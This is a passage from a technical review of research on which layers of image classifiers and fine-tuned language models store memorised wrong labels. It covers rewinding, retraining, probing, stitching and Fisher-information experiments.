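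A network that has fitted random labels must also begin grouping images by label at some layer, because the input images are not grouped this way and the outputs are grouped almost perfectly. The result is informative because it shows that the grouping appears late and suddenly.

Stephenson and colleagues therefore also experimented on the weights. They took the VGG-16 network after 1,000 epochs and rewound one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch, leaving the others unchanged. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy to more than 90% of the best they could have achieved by stopping training early. Rewinding an early layer gave no such recovery at any rewind point, and the further back they rewound it, the lower the test accuracy.

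This experiment gives much stronger evidence than the activations alone. According to the layer sizes Stephenson and colleagues list, the last convolutional layer holds about 2.4 million of the network's 34 million weights. The three fully connected layers after it hold about 19 million, which kept their final values throughout the experiment. Changing about 7% of the weights therefore reversed most of the drop in test accuracy that memorisation had caused.

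Even so, this layer may not store the memorised examples. The fully connected layers had learned to work with its final output, so rewinding it could disrupt memorised answers that depend on weights before or after it. A failure to recover accuracy by rewinding an early layer also does not show that the layer stored few examples. Every later layer relies on its features, so rewinding it would lower test accuracy even if it had stored many.

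The results for other networks add to the doubt. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In ResNet-18, rewinding the last convolutional layer worked best when it restored the layer's random starting weights. A ResNet's shortcuts can carry activations past a layer, which may be why the network could do without this one.

The rewinding curves also show that the weights of early layers took longer to settle than those of late layers, even though early layers' activations settled first. Stable activations therefore don't prove that a layer has stopped learning. Later experiments that replaced or retrained parts of a network, including those in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that memorisation was spread over many layers.

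### Why training ignores wrong labels at first

One might suppose that early layers memorise less because the training signal fades as it travels back from the output. Stephenson and colleagues measured the gradients and found that they did not vanish in the early layers. They offer a different explanation for the delay in memorisation, which starts from the usual loss for classification:

L = −⟨Σ_c P(c|x) N_c(x)⟩ + ⟨log Σ_c exp N_c(x)⟩

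N_c(x) is the network's score for class c, P(c|x) is 1 for the training label and 0 for every other class, and the angle brackets mean an average over the training set. Only the left-hand term contains the labels. For a weight in the last layer that connects feature β to class c, the gradient of this term is

−⟨P(c|x) (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β)⟩

where φ_β(x) is the feature's activation for image x and φ̄_β is its average over all images. The weight changes only to the extent that images labelled c activate the feature more, or less, than images in general do.

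CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with half the labels permuted, about 250 real clocks keep the label "clock" and about 250 arbitrary images receive it. If a feature happens to respond to round dials, the real clocks tend to activate it more than average, so their contributions add up. The arbitrary images activate it sometimes more and sometimes less than average, so their contributions mostly cancel, leaving an average of about 1/√250, or 6%, of a single image's typical deviation.

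The term without labels has little effect at this point either, because a new network gives every class nearly the same probability and the parts of its gradient almost cancel. Correctly labelled images therefore dominate the early updates, and the features the network learns from them also suit the mislabelled images. This explains why the network classifies many mislabelled images correctly for a time.

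Stephenson and colleagues confirmed in VGG-16 that correctly labelled images at first contributed far more to the label-dependent gradient than mislabelled ones. Their derivation applies only near the starting weights, where a network behaves almost like a linear function of its input. Because it applies to every layer, it explains why memorisation comes late in training, but not why its signs appear in late layers. One hint is that mislabelled images contributed heavily from early in training in the last two layers of AlexNet, and contributed more in the later layers of ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet.

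### Correct labels inside networks that fitted wrong ones

If late layers regroup images by their memorised labels, they might lose the information needed to classify new images correctly. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) tested whether a probe could still recover this information. They call a network's recoverable ability to classify new images latent generalisation.

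For each label, their probe takes the activations of all training images with that label and finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation. These directions define the subspace for that class. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activation. It learns from the same partly wrong labels as the network.

At the best layer, the probe was usually much more accurate on test images than the network itself. The probe accuracies below follow from the relative gains that Ketha and Ramaswamy report:

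| Network and data | Labels randomised | Network | Probe at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| | 80% | 32% | 83% |
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 61% | 82% |
| | 80% | 26% | 74% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 40% | 21% | 31% |
| | 80% | 3% | 5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 52% | 62% |
| | 80% | 20% | 44% |

Randomising 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset makes about 72% of all its labels wrong, because a random draw sometimes gives an image its correct label. The probe was less accurate than the network only for ResNet-18 with 20% of the labels randomised, and the difference was small.

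The probe also recovered correct labels for training images. With 40% of the labels randomised, 64% remained correct in the ten-class datasets. At the second hidden layer of the perceptron, the probe still put over 90% of the training images in their true classes, so it must have corrected at least 70% of the wrong labels. In the small convolutional network, it put about 85% of the images in their true classes at the first layer after the convolutions. In AlexNet, it did so for about 60% at a fully connected layer, no more than the share of labels that were already correct.

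Some of this ability does not come from training. Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the same probe to networks with random weights, and it was more accurate than the fully trained networks except at low levels of label noise. The probe usually did better on a trained network than on a random one, but it did worse for the perceptron on MNIST with 80% label noise. The jump from 32% to 83% is therefore poor evidence that training created generalisable features. The probe averages over many labels, and the examples given each label still include more true members of that class than of any other, so the errors partly cancel.

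As another control, Ketha and Ramaswamy took networks trained only on correct labels and fitted the probe to labels that they randomised after training. In AlexNet, the probe reproduced these randomised labels with high accuracy. The larger layers of AlexNet have 4,096 dimensions, while each class of CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images. A subspace fitted to so few images passes close to all of them, whatever their labels. Recovering wrong training labels from a layer with a probe therefore does not prove that the network memorised them.

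Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tracked probe accuracy during training. In most networks, it rose with the network's test accuracy and peaked at about the same time. As memorisation set in, the network's test accuracy fell steeply, while probe accuracy at the layers where probes did best fell less and levelled off higher.

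The probe was usually most accurate on the layers with the most dimensions, wherever they were in the network. In ResNet-18 these were the earliest two layers that the researchers probed, with 16,384 dimensions each. At high levels of label noise, the probe on these layers was more accurate before the network was trained than the network itself was at its best epoch. On the earlier of the two layers, the probe's accuracy hardly changed as the network trained. Good probe results from early layers may therefore be due more to the layers' size and to the input than to features created by training.

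In 2026 Ketha and Ramaswamy also designed a linear probe that represents each class by a single direction. It often did better than the original, especially with many wrong labels, though not in the early layers of ResNet-18. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe trained to fit the labels, usually did worse. Ketha and Ramaswamy speculate that minimising the error on wrong labels conflicts with classifying new images correctly.

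The new probe has the same form as a network's last layer, so its class directions, fitted to the activations just before that layer, can replace the trained weights. In most networks, this replacement raised test accuracy without further training. Where accuracy on the training set was also measured, it tended to drop to roughly the share of given labels that were correct, as one would expect if the edited network no longer reproduced the wrong ones.

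These networks had therefore kept useful information about the true classes up to the last layer, even while producing memorised answers. The same late layer can support both generalisation and memorisation, depending on the weights applied to its output. The edit does not show that the last layer's weights had stored the wrong labels, since they could produce those labels only because the incoming activations already distinguished the memorised images.

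Ordinary training after the edit often brought the memorisation back. In ResNet-18, the edit lowered test accuracy when fewer labels were wrong, because none of the probes on its later layers did better than the network itself. Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test transformers.

### Network depth and memorisation

The experiments so far compare layers within a network. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, in *Are all layers created equal* (2025), also compared networks of different depths, using a measure from research on neural collapse. Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier, late in training, to give all images of a class nearly the same activation in its last layers and to push the classes apart. For classes k and k′ at a given layer, Zhou and colleagues calculate

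(σ_k² + σ_k′²) / (2 ‖h_k − h_k′‖²)

where σ_k² is the spread of the activations within class k and h_k is their average. A small value means tight classes that lie far apart. They add the values for all pairs of classes, once for clean data and once for the data with wrong labels, and define

memorisation ratio = (sum for clean data) / (sum for noisy data)

If the sums are 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio is 2, so the layer groups images more tightly by the noisy labels than it groups clean data by the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues call a layer with a ratio above 1 a memorisation layer.

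They trained ResNets and Swin-Transformers, which are vision transformers organised in stages, on CIFAR-10 with random label noise. In every ResNet, the ratio rose from layer to layer and exceeded 1 in the last few. Linear probe results were consistent with this, as label noise hardly affected accuracy on clean test images in the first layers but lowered it in later ones. In the Swin-Transformers, the ratio stayed below 1 at every layer.

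At the same level of label noise, deeper ResNets had higher memorisation ratios and classified clean images less accurately than shallower ones. For Swin-Transformers, both trends were reversed. The same patterns appeared on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators mislabelled up to 40% of the images.

When Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the pixels instead of corrupting the labels, the effects of depth reversed. Deeper Swin-Transformers had clearly higher ratios and did worse on clean images, while in ResNets the ratio hardly changed with depth and accuracy improved slightly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that convolutions smooth out pixel noise before it reaches later layers. Deeper networks therefore don't always memorise more, even within one family.

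The comparison of wrong labels is also incomplete, because Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong labels each network had fitted. They trained every network for 200 epochs with weight decay and random cropping and flipping of the images, all of which make memorising harder. A Swin-Transformer that had fitted few of the wrong labels would have a low memorisation ratio at every layer, whether or not its architecture resists memorisation. Two other vision transformers in the study did not completely fit even the correct labels of CIFAR-10, so incomplete training could plausibly explain at least part of the difference.

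## What happens when single layers are replaced or retrained

A layer's activations also depend on all the weights before it, so they don't isolate the layer's own effect. Researchers can test the layer more directly by changing only its weights and checking which of the network's answers change, since any difference must come from that layer. Such experiments have produced much of the evidence against the view that late layers memorise.

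### What each test can prove

Even these experiments do not show directly where a network stores an example. If resetting layer 6 makes a network lose a wrong label it had memorised, layer 6 may have stored the label, or it may only have passed on information that a later layer needed. If the network keeps the label after the reset, layer 6 may still have stored it, because another layer may hold a second copy.

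| Change | If the wrong labels survive | If they disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Reset or rewind one layer | The network did not need what the layer had learned since that point | The layer stored them, or other layers relied on its output |
| Reset one layer, then retrain it on correctly labelled examples | The other layers hold enough information to produce them | Nothing certain |
| Switch off a few neurons | The network did not need those neurons for them | The network needed those neurons, and perhaps others too |
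| Join early layers of one network to late layers of another | The layers kept from the memorising network are enough | The layers left out mattered |

### Layers that can be reset without loss

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran the basic experiment in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, which has the same title as the later paper by Zhou and colleagues. They trained networks on correctly labelled images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and saved the weights before training and after every epoch. They then replaced the weights of one layer in the trained network and measured the test error without further training. They either restored the layer's initial random weights, which they call re-initialisation, or drew new ones from the same distribution, which they call re-randomisation.

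A layer is called ambient if resetting it barely changes the network's accuracy, and critical otherwise. No fixed threshold separates the two groups, but they were easy to tell apart because resetting a critical layer typically reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical when reset to its starting weights. However, replacing any layer's weights with new random ones ruined the network. The starting weights contain no information about the images, so the other layers had probably learned to work with those particular random numbers. The distance between a layer's starting and final weights did not predict whether it was critical, so the ambient layers were not just the ones that had changed less during training. Late layers were more ambient in wider networks, and the effect was weaker on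 CIFAR-10, which is harder than MNIST.

VGG networks had more critical layers, again mostly early ones. In ResNets the critical layers were spread through the network, and often included the first block of each stage. The shortcut around that block has to change the size of the activations, whereas the other shortcuts carry them past unchanged, which is probably why many of the other blocks worked even with new random weights. More of these other blocks were critical on ImageNet, especially in small ResNets.

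Zhang, Bengio and Singer also tried leaving blocks untrained from the start, or removing them before training. These are the test errors, in per cent, for all blocks except the first in each stage:

| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset (average) | All these blocks left untrained | All these blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
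| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

A trained network can do without any one of its ambient layers, but resetting all of them at once generally gave poor results. Resetting every other layer, about half of the total, could work. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports a similar problem for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. No single block of layers accounted for all of a network's shortcut learning, and the blocks' separate contributions usually did not add up to 100%.

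These experiments used correct labels and measured accuracy on new images, so they do not measure memorisation. Resetting a late layer would leave test accuracy intact whether the layer only stored training examples or did nothing useful.

The main networks had neither weight decay nor batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training). Adding these did not change the overall pattern, but in some of the networks with batch normalisation, rewinding a layer to the end of the first epoch did more damage than resetting it to its random initial weights. Rewinding curves are harder to interpret because rewinding a layer further does not always disturb the network more.

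### Gradients, rewinding and retraining with wrong labels

Maini, Mozer and colleagues extended this approach to memorised examples in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They changed 10% of the training labels to a wrong class in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer for 50 epochs, then ran three tests on the layers.

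**Gradient shares.** For every layer l, they compared the size of the gradient from the correctly labelled examples with that from the mislabelled ones:

‖∂L(S_c)/∂θ_l‖ and ‖∂L(S_n)/∂θ_l‖

S_c and S_n are the correctly labelled and mislabelled parts of the training set, and L is the loss summed over each part. Both values are divided by the square root of the number of weights in the layer. They were nearly equal in every layer, although only a tenth of the examples were mislabelled. The two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 in all layers for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

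Maini and colleagues conclude that wrong labels influence every layer and work against the learning of correct ones. Their test is weaker evidence than it appears about where memorisation happens. The gradients from wrongly and correctly labelled examples add up to the total gradient, which was much smaller than either, so the two must have similar lengths and nearly opposite directions. Any layer that has nearly finished learning would show this pattern, however much it memorised.

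**Rewinding.** They next rewound one layer at a time and measured accuracy separately on the correctly labelled and the mislabelled training examples. At epoch 30 the networks still reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. Yet rewinding one of the last layers to a point before epoch 30 hardly reduced the share of wrong labels that the finished network reproduced. The network could therefore reproduce the wrong labels without what that layer had learned during memorisation.

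The most critical layers varied with the network and the data. In ResNet-50, stage 3 mattered most on CIFAR-10, but stage 4, the last stage, mattered most on MNIST. The layers that were critical for mislabelled examples were also critical for correctly labelled ones, so rewinding could not distinguish a layer that stores wrong labels from one that the whole network relies on.

**Retraining.** To address this problem, in the third test Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labelled examples only. A network that retained nothing from the mislabelled images would mostly give their true classes, and so would score close to zero on the wrong labels. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the retrained network scored nearly 100% on those labels.

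For example, a network might learn to label a photograph of a cat as a dog, and still do so after someone retrains layer 6 without that photograph. Layers 1 to 5 may already give the photograph activations like those of real dogs, in which case any layer that has learned to recognise dogs will treat it as one. Alternatively, layer 6 may pass on some unusual detail of the photograph, which later layers use to produce the answer "dog".

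If a layer is retrained only on correctly labelled examples and the network again predicts the wrong labels for the mislabelled ones, the other layers must have supplied those labels. Maini and colleagues call such a layer redundant for memorisation. If the wrong labels do not return, the layer may still be redundant. Many settings of its weights fit the correctly labelled examples, but only some work with the information that the other layers hold about the mislabelled ones, and retraining may have ended on a setting that does not. When layer 5 was retrained on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels passed 70% and then fell below 10%, so the other layers held the information even though the final network did not use it. Maini and colleagues therefore count a layer as redundant if this accuracy was high at any point during retraining.

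Their web summary describes layers 4 and 5 as more important for memorisation because they did not reach 100% in this test, an inference the paper warns against.

Even if the test succeeds, the original layer may have held a copy of information that other layers also held. Because the test covers one layer at a time, it also cannot rule out a group of layers. If the last three layers shared the memorised information, each could be redundant even though the three together were essential, much like the ambient layers in Zhang, Bengio and Singer's experiments.

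Maini and colleagues repeated the tests without wrong labels. For memorised examples, they used images that networks usually misclassify when not trained on them, an approximation of the leave-one-out score. Whichever layer of ResNet-9 they retrained on typical images only, accuracy on the unusual images reached about 100% at some point. Memorisation of correctly labelled but unusual images therefore seems at least as spread out across layers as memorisation of wrong labels. Some of these images may have been easier to recover, though, because an unusual cat still shares features with other cats.

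### Individual neurons

If no single layer holds a memorised example, a small set of neurons in several layers might. Maini and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. They switched off neurons until the network changed its answer for one chosen training example, counting each channel (the output of one filter) in the convolutional layers as a neuron.

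At each step they picked the neuron with the largest value of

∇_θl [ ℓ(F(x_i), y_i) − (1/n) Σ_j ℓ(F(x_j), y_j) ]

The first term is the loss on the chosen example and the second is the average loss on the training data, which they estimated from a random batch. The search therefore favours neurons that matter for this example but not for the others. They averaged the network's output over five copies of the image with random noise added, because otherwise the search might have found neurons whose removal acts like an adversarial perturbation.

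In one experiment, researchers removed neurons from a network until its answer to a given example changed, and repeated this for 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled examples. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled example and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled examples, fewer than ten were enough. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10 percentage points higher after the removals for mislabelled examples than after those for correctly labelled ones. The removed neurons came from many layers, and their distribution over layers was similar for both groups.

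Disabling five neurons is enough to change a memorised answer, but those neurons may not be where the answer is stored. A correctly labelled cat may have whiskers, ears and fur that all support its label, so the network can lose several neurons and still be right. A mislabelled cat has no such support, and its label may depend on a margin so narrow that almost any well-chosen damage would erase it. The number of neurons needed to change an answer would then measure how fragile the answer is, which would also explain why it helps to find wrong labels. It scored 0.89 at detecting mislabelled examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.87 and 0.93 for two existing methods based on how quickly networks learn or forget an example.

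Wang and colleagues provide some independent support from networks trained without labels. The individual units that memorised most in these networks matched the most memorised images, which were atypical. Maini and colleagues also used their finding to design a form of dropout that directs memorisation into chosen neurons.

### Two conflicting results from rewinding

In the rewinding experiment of Stephenson and colleagues, resetting the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to an earlier epoch undid most of the damage from memorisation. Maini and colleagues rewound late layers and found that the memorised labels mostly survived. The two experiments differ in several ways:

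| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 50% of labels randomised in the main experiments | 10% changed to a wrong class |
| Data | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN |
| Networks | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
| Training | 1,000 epochs with small steps | 50 epochs with much larger steps |
| Outcome after rewinding | Accuracy on test images and on the whole training set | Accuracy on correctly labelled and mislabelled training examples separately |

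The most important difference is in the outcome measured. The network has no memorised wrong labels for test images, so test accuracy shows only how far memorisation has harmed the classification of new images. A network could regain its accuracy on test images and still give the wrong label for every mislabelled training image, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other.

In practice, however, a network can recover test accuracy and stop reproducing the wrong labels it had memorised at the same time. This seems to have happened in most of the networks whose last layer Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced. The rewound VGG-16 may also have stopped reproducing many of its wrong labels. If so, the two studies would still disagree about late layers.

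The amount of label noise could explain some of this. One group used random labels for half of CIFAR-100, or 25,000 images, and the other for a tenth of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images. A network may fit a few exceptions through small adjustments in many layers, but have to rearrange whole classes in its last layers when half of the labels are random. Neither group varied the noise widely enough in its rewinding experiments to test this, as Maini and colleagues went only from 5% to 20%.

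Training length may also matter, because over 1,000 epochs the late layers of VGG-16 had much longer to change after the network first began to memorise. Architecture is a less complete explanation. Shortcuts help a ResNet tolerate a reset layer, but Stephenson and colleagues found that rewinding late layers helped in ResNet-18 too.

The remaining disagreement is about what rewinding proves. Restoring test accuracy by changing one late layer shows that the layer contributes to the loss of accuracy, while the retraining test shows that the memorised information need not be in any single late layer. These findings can both be true if earlier layers distinguish the mislabelled images and late layers use that distinction to produce the outputs. Applying the retraining test to Stephenson and colleagues' VGG-16, trained with half of the labels random, would show whether its last convolutional layer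 held information that the other layers lacked.

### Stitching clean and noisy networks together

Retraining a single layer leaves the rest of the memorising network in place. Model stitching replaces many layers at once with layers from a different network. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe the method as

stitched network(x) = B_{>l}( s( A_{≤l}(x) ) )

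A simple layer s connects the first l layers of network A, written A_{≤l}, to the layers of network B after layer l, written B_{>l}. Both networks stay frozen while s is trained. If the combined network is about as accurate as B, the early layers of A provide the information that the late layers of B require. A score that only compares activations cannot show this, because activations may differ in ways that do not affect the output of later layers.

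Bansal and colleagues found that good networks with the same architecture could be stitched together with no loss of accuracy, even when one was trained with labels and the other without. Stitching is therefore unlikely to fail just because two networks started from different random weights.

In *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026) used model stitching to compare a clean network, trained on correct labels, with a noisy one that had memorised a set of labels, some of them wrong. They tested a small convolutional network and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with several levels of label noise.

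Removing the effect of label noise from the early layers of the noisy network drastically reduced memorisation and improved generalisation. It also made the late layers function more like those of the clean network. Cleaning all the layers up to a certain point was enough for the network to generalise about as well as one trained without noise, even though the later layers still came from training on wrong labels.

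In the reverse combination, with noisy early layers and clean late ones, the network could not memorise perfectly, even though clean early layers had been enough for good generalisation. Gupta and colleagues take this asymmetry to mean that late layers matter most for memorising, while early layers matter as much as late ones for generalising.

Their first result limits that conclusion. If late layers stored the wrong labels independently, cleaning the early layers would not remove so much memorisation. It seems more likely that late layers produce the memorised answers from small differences between images, and that these differences reach them only through early layers trained on the same wrong labels. Memorisation would then need both halves of the network. This fits the results of Maini and colleagues, because retraining one layer at a time leaves most of both halves intact.

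### Separating memorised examples within a layer

Resetting a layer discards everything it has learned. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tried to remove only the part of a layer that serves memorised examples. They used the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights:

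F = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_c p(c|x_i) s_ic s_icᵀ, with s_ic = ∇_θ log p(c|x_i)

Here p(c|x_i) is the probability that the network gives to class c for image x_i, and the average is over N images. The eigenvectors of the matrix F are directions in weight space. Changing the weights along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue strongly affects the outputs, averaged over the images.

The reasoning is that many images depend on a generalisable feature, so their contributions to F add up in the same direction. A direction that matters for only one memorised image contributes about 1/N as much. Keeping only the directions with the largest eigenvalues should therefore preserve general features and remove memorised ones. For each layer of a trained ResNet-20, Bernstein and colleagues calculated F and kept only the part of the layer's weights along the top k directions.

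In one experiment, 500 images of random noise, each with a random label, were added to CIFAR-10, and the network was trained until it classified every training image correctly. Nothing in a noise image predicts its label, so the network had to memorise the label. In the first layer, which has 432 weights, keeping about 45 directions gave nearly full accuracy on ordinary training and test images, but below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on all three sets rose together as the number of directions kept increased, so no number gave high accuracy on ordinary images and low accuracy on noise.

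This means that the last layer uses the same directions for memorised noise as for real photographs. An image of noise labelled "truck" reaches it with activations like those of a real truck, so the last layer can classify it without a special rule. This fits the retraining test, in which the last layer could learn from correctly labelled images alone and still reproduce wrong labels. The result does not prove that the first layer stores the noise images, because that layer may only need extra detail in its filters to pass on their fine random texture, which is unlike that of any photograph.

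Mislabelled photographs are a harder test because they look like the other photographs. Bernstein and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and repeated the procedure. The top directions of the first layer again favoured the correctly labelled images, but no choice of k removed the wrong labels completely. Some mislabelled images regained their true classes, at a rate well above chance.

For the second-to-last convolutional layer, the memorised labels could be separated when F contained only correctly labelled images, and the network partly recovered the true labels. The separation was much weaker when F included mislabelled images. For the whole network, there was almost no separation. Whether a layer appears to separate memorisation from generalisation therefore depends partly on the data used to measure it, and choosing only correctly labelled images requires knowing which labels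 are wrong.

The two kinds of memorised image also differed in how much they shared weights. Bernstein and colleagues took one noise image, found the nine directions that affected it most, and removed them from the network. Accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. Doing the same for a mislabelled photograph left accuracy on all the mislabelled photographs at 99.8%. The noise images therefore seem to rely on shared directions, and each mislabelled photograph on more specific ones.

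A simple linear model shows why discarding weak directions can improve predictions. Each example has r informative features and d random numbers that identify it, like a barcode. When some labels are wrong, a model fitted to n examples uses the barcode to help reproduce the errors. Deleting the barcode weights after fitting reduces the expected squared error on new examples by

V × d / (n − r − d − 1)

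where V is the variance that the wrong labels add. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and a 200-number barcode, the reduction is V × 200/789, or about a quarter of V. The formula assumes that the informative features are strong enough to stand apart from the barcode. If they are weak, deleting the weakest directions discards useful information too.

Bernstein and colleagues also trained a small three-layer transformer on a fixed set of regression problems. It first learned to solve new problems and later overfitted to its training problems. Keeping only the top directions in the feedforward part of the second layer improved its results on new problems, closing about half of the gap to its best performance during training. The same change to any other part worsened its results on both training and new problems. In this model, the feedforward part of the second layer seems to hold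 most of the memorised information. The models in this study were all small, and the method ignores interactions between layers, so the pattern may differ in larger networks.

### Freezing early layers late in training

Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, tested whether early layers still need training late in a run by freezing them at epoch 150 and training the rest until epoch 300. Test accuracy was slightly lower and less stable than when all the layers continued to learn, at each of the three boundaries they tried between frozen and trained layers. This would not be expected if early layers learned only general features and finished early.

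They explain this by the continual change in the early layers. Late layers receive slightly different features for the same image at every epoch, which may have a similar effect to training on slightly altered copies of the image. To study this, Ruan and colleagues joined early layers saved at one epoch to late layers saved at another, as in stitching but without a trained layer between them. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, late layers from epoch 300 reached over 98% accuracy on the training images with early layers from any epoch after 150, including those from after epoch 300 and up to epoch 500, whose features the late layers had never received in training.

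The network's weights still moved by about 7% of their overall size between epochs 150 and 300, and late layers from epoch 1,000 did worse with early layers from epoch 300 than with more recent ones. When 40% of the training labels were random, these combined networks gave much less consistent answers on both ordinary and blurred test images. This suggests that late layers trained on wrong labels depend more closely on the exact state of the early layers, which agrees with the stitching results of Gupta and colleagues.

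In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues kept the first one or two blocks of a trained ResNet-20, then reset and retrained all the later layers. Test accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.2% with one block kept and to 91.5% with two. The average error on corrupted images rose from 31.6% to 32.6% and 32.9%, respectively. Early features from a trained network therefore support nearly the same accuracy when the later layers are retrained.

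The changing features are only one possible reason for the loss from freezing. A network with frozen layers also has fewer weights to adjust, and its early layers can no longer adapt to changes in the later ones. Training the late layers on artificially varied features from frozen early layers would help separate these explanations. The loss was small, so freezing early layers may still be worthwhile when computing time matters more than a fraction of a point.

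## Where language and image-generation models hold memorised data

Most of the experiments described so far used image classifiers. Studies of language models and image generators cover three kinds of memorisation: learning wrong labels, reciting training text verbatim, and generating near copies of training images. The evidence about which layers hold the memorised data differs between the three.

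### Wrong labels in text classifiers

Dankers and Titov (2024) come closest to matching the image experiments in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* They fine-tuned four 12-layer language models (BERT, OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M) separately on each of 12 classification tasks. Five tasks test language understanding, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the other seven cover sentiment, hate speech and topic. In every task they changed 15% of the training labels to a different class and trained for 50 epochs, long enough for the models to fit nearly all of them.

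They then looked for the layers responsible in four ways:

| Method | Procedure | Sign that a layer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Reset some neighbouring layers to their weights before fine-tuning, then retrain them on correctly labelled examples | The model stops giving the wrong labels |
| Swapping | Replace some neighbouring layers with those of a model fine-tuned on the original labels | The model stops giving the wrong labels |
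| Gradients | Calculate how strongly forgetting the wrong labels would change each layer's weights | The gradient is large |
| Probing | Fit a probe at each layer to tell mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones | The probe does better than at the layer before |

The first method is the retraining test that Maini and colleagues used on ResNets, extended to groups of layers.

Dankers and Titov checked the methods on models in which they knew where the memorisation was. They fine-tuned all the layers on one task, but only two layers (the first two, the sixth and seventh, or the last two) on a second task, the one with wrong labels. Swapping and retraining nearly always gave one of those two layers the highest score. Gradients and probing did so only slightly more than 60% of the time, and for Pythia the gradients hardly beat random guessing. The control favours swapping and retraining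 because it confines memorisation to whole layers, which are what these methods replace. Dankers and Titov warn that swapping and retraining may be less accurate when every layer is free to change.

In ordinary fine-tuned models, no single layer held the wrong labels. For most combinations of model and task, changing any one layer removed less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two cases that Dankers and Titov describe in detail, removing all of it required changing 7 to 10 layers. The ResNet experiments had not measured this, because they tested only one layer at a time.

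To compare tasks, they calculated a centre of gravity for memorisation:

M-CoG = Σ α_i · i, summed over layers i = 1 to 12

Here α_i is the importance of layer i. For swapping and retraining, it is the share of wrong labels that the model lost, averaged over the changes that included layer i and scaled so that the 12 values add up to 1. If every layer mattered equally, the centre of gravity would be 6.5. Most results were slightly below this, towards the early layers. The averages include changes to 10 or 11 layers at once, which raise the scores of almost all layers, so the measure stays near the middle even when some layers matter much more than others. The order of the tasks is therefore more informative than the values, and it was similar in all four models (an average rank correlation of 0.85 for retraining).

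Dankers and Titov also followed the mislabelled examples through the layers. They drew a line between the average activations of each pair of classes and measured where the mislabelled examples fell along it. The examples moved gradually from their original class to the assigned one, starting in the first layers. Replacing the first six layers of OPT-125M with those of a correctly trained model prevented this movement in every task, while replacing the last six prevented it in only a few. They explain that a change works best before the activations have moved too far. As in the image experiments, though, replacing the early layers may only have deprived the later layers of the input they need.

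Early layers mattered most for memorisation in the language-understanding tasks, and later layers mattered more in topic classification. This surprised Dankers and Titov, since many researchers consider language understanding the more complex skill and expect it to depend on later layers. How well the model generalised best predicted the difference. For each task, they measured the share of examples whose label the model gave a better-than-chance probability when the example was not in its training set. The higher this share, the later the layer at which mislabelled examples came closer to their assigned class than to their original one (a rank correlation of 0.75 across all models, and between 0.72 and 0.94 within each model). The share correlated less strongly with the centre of gravity, at 0.56. Many of the tasks with late memorisation had more than two classes, but reducing them to two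 changed the results only slightly.

A possible reason is that a model with good general features identifies the true class first, so a wrong label can override that prediction only in later layers. On a task where the model generalises poorly, it has to memorise many of the correct labels too, so there may be little for a wrong label to override. This would help explain why signs of memorisation appear late in image classifiers, which generalise well on datasets such as CIFAR-10. However, a correlation over 12 tasks cannot confirm this explanation.

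The importance of early layers may also be specific to small models. In the 24-layer OPT-1.3B, swapping the middle layers removed memorisation most effectively and the very first layers mattered much less, although the tasks ranked in a similar order. OPT-1.3B also has more than ten times as many weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

### Correct answers computed before wrong ones

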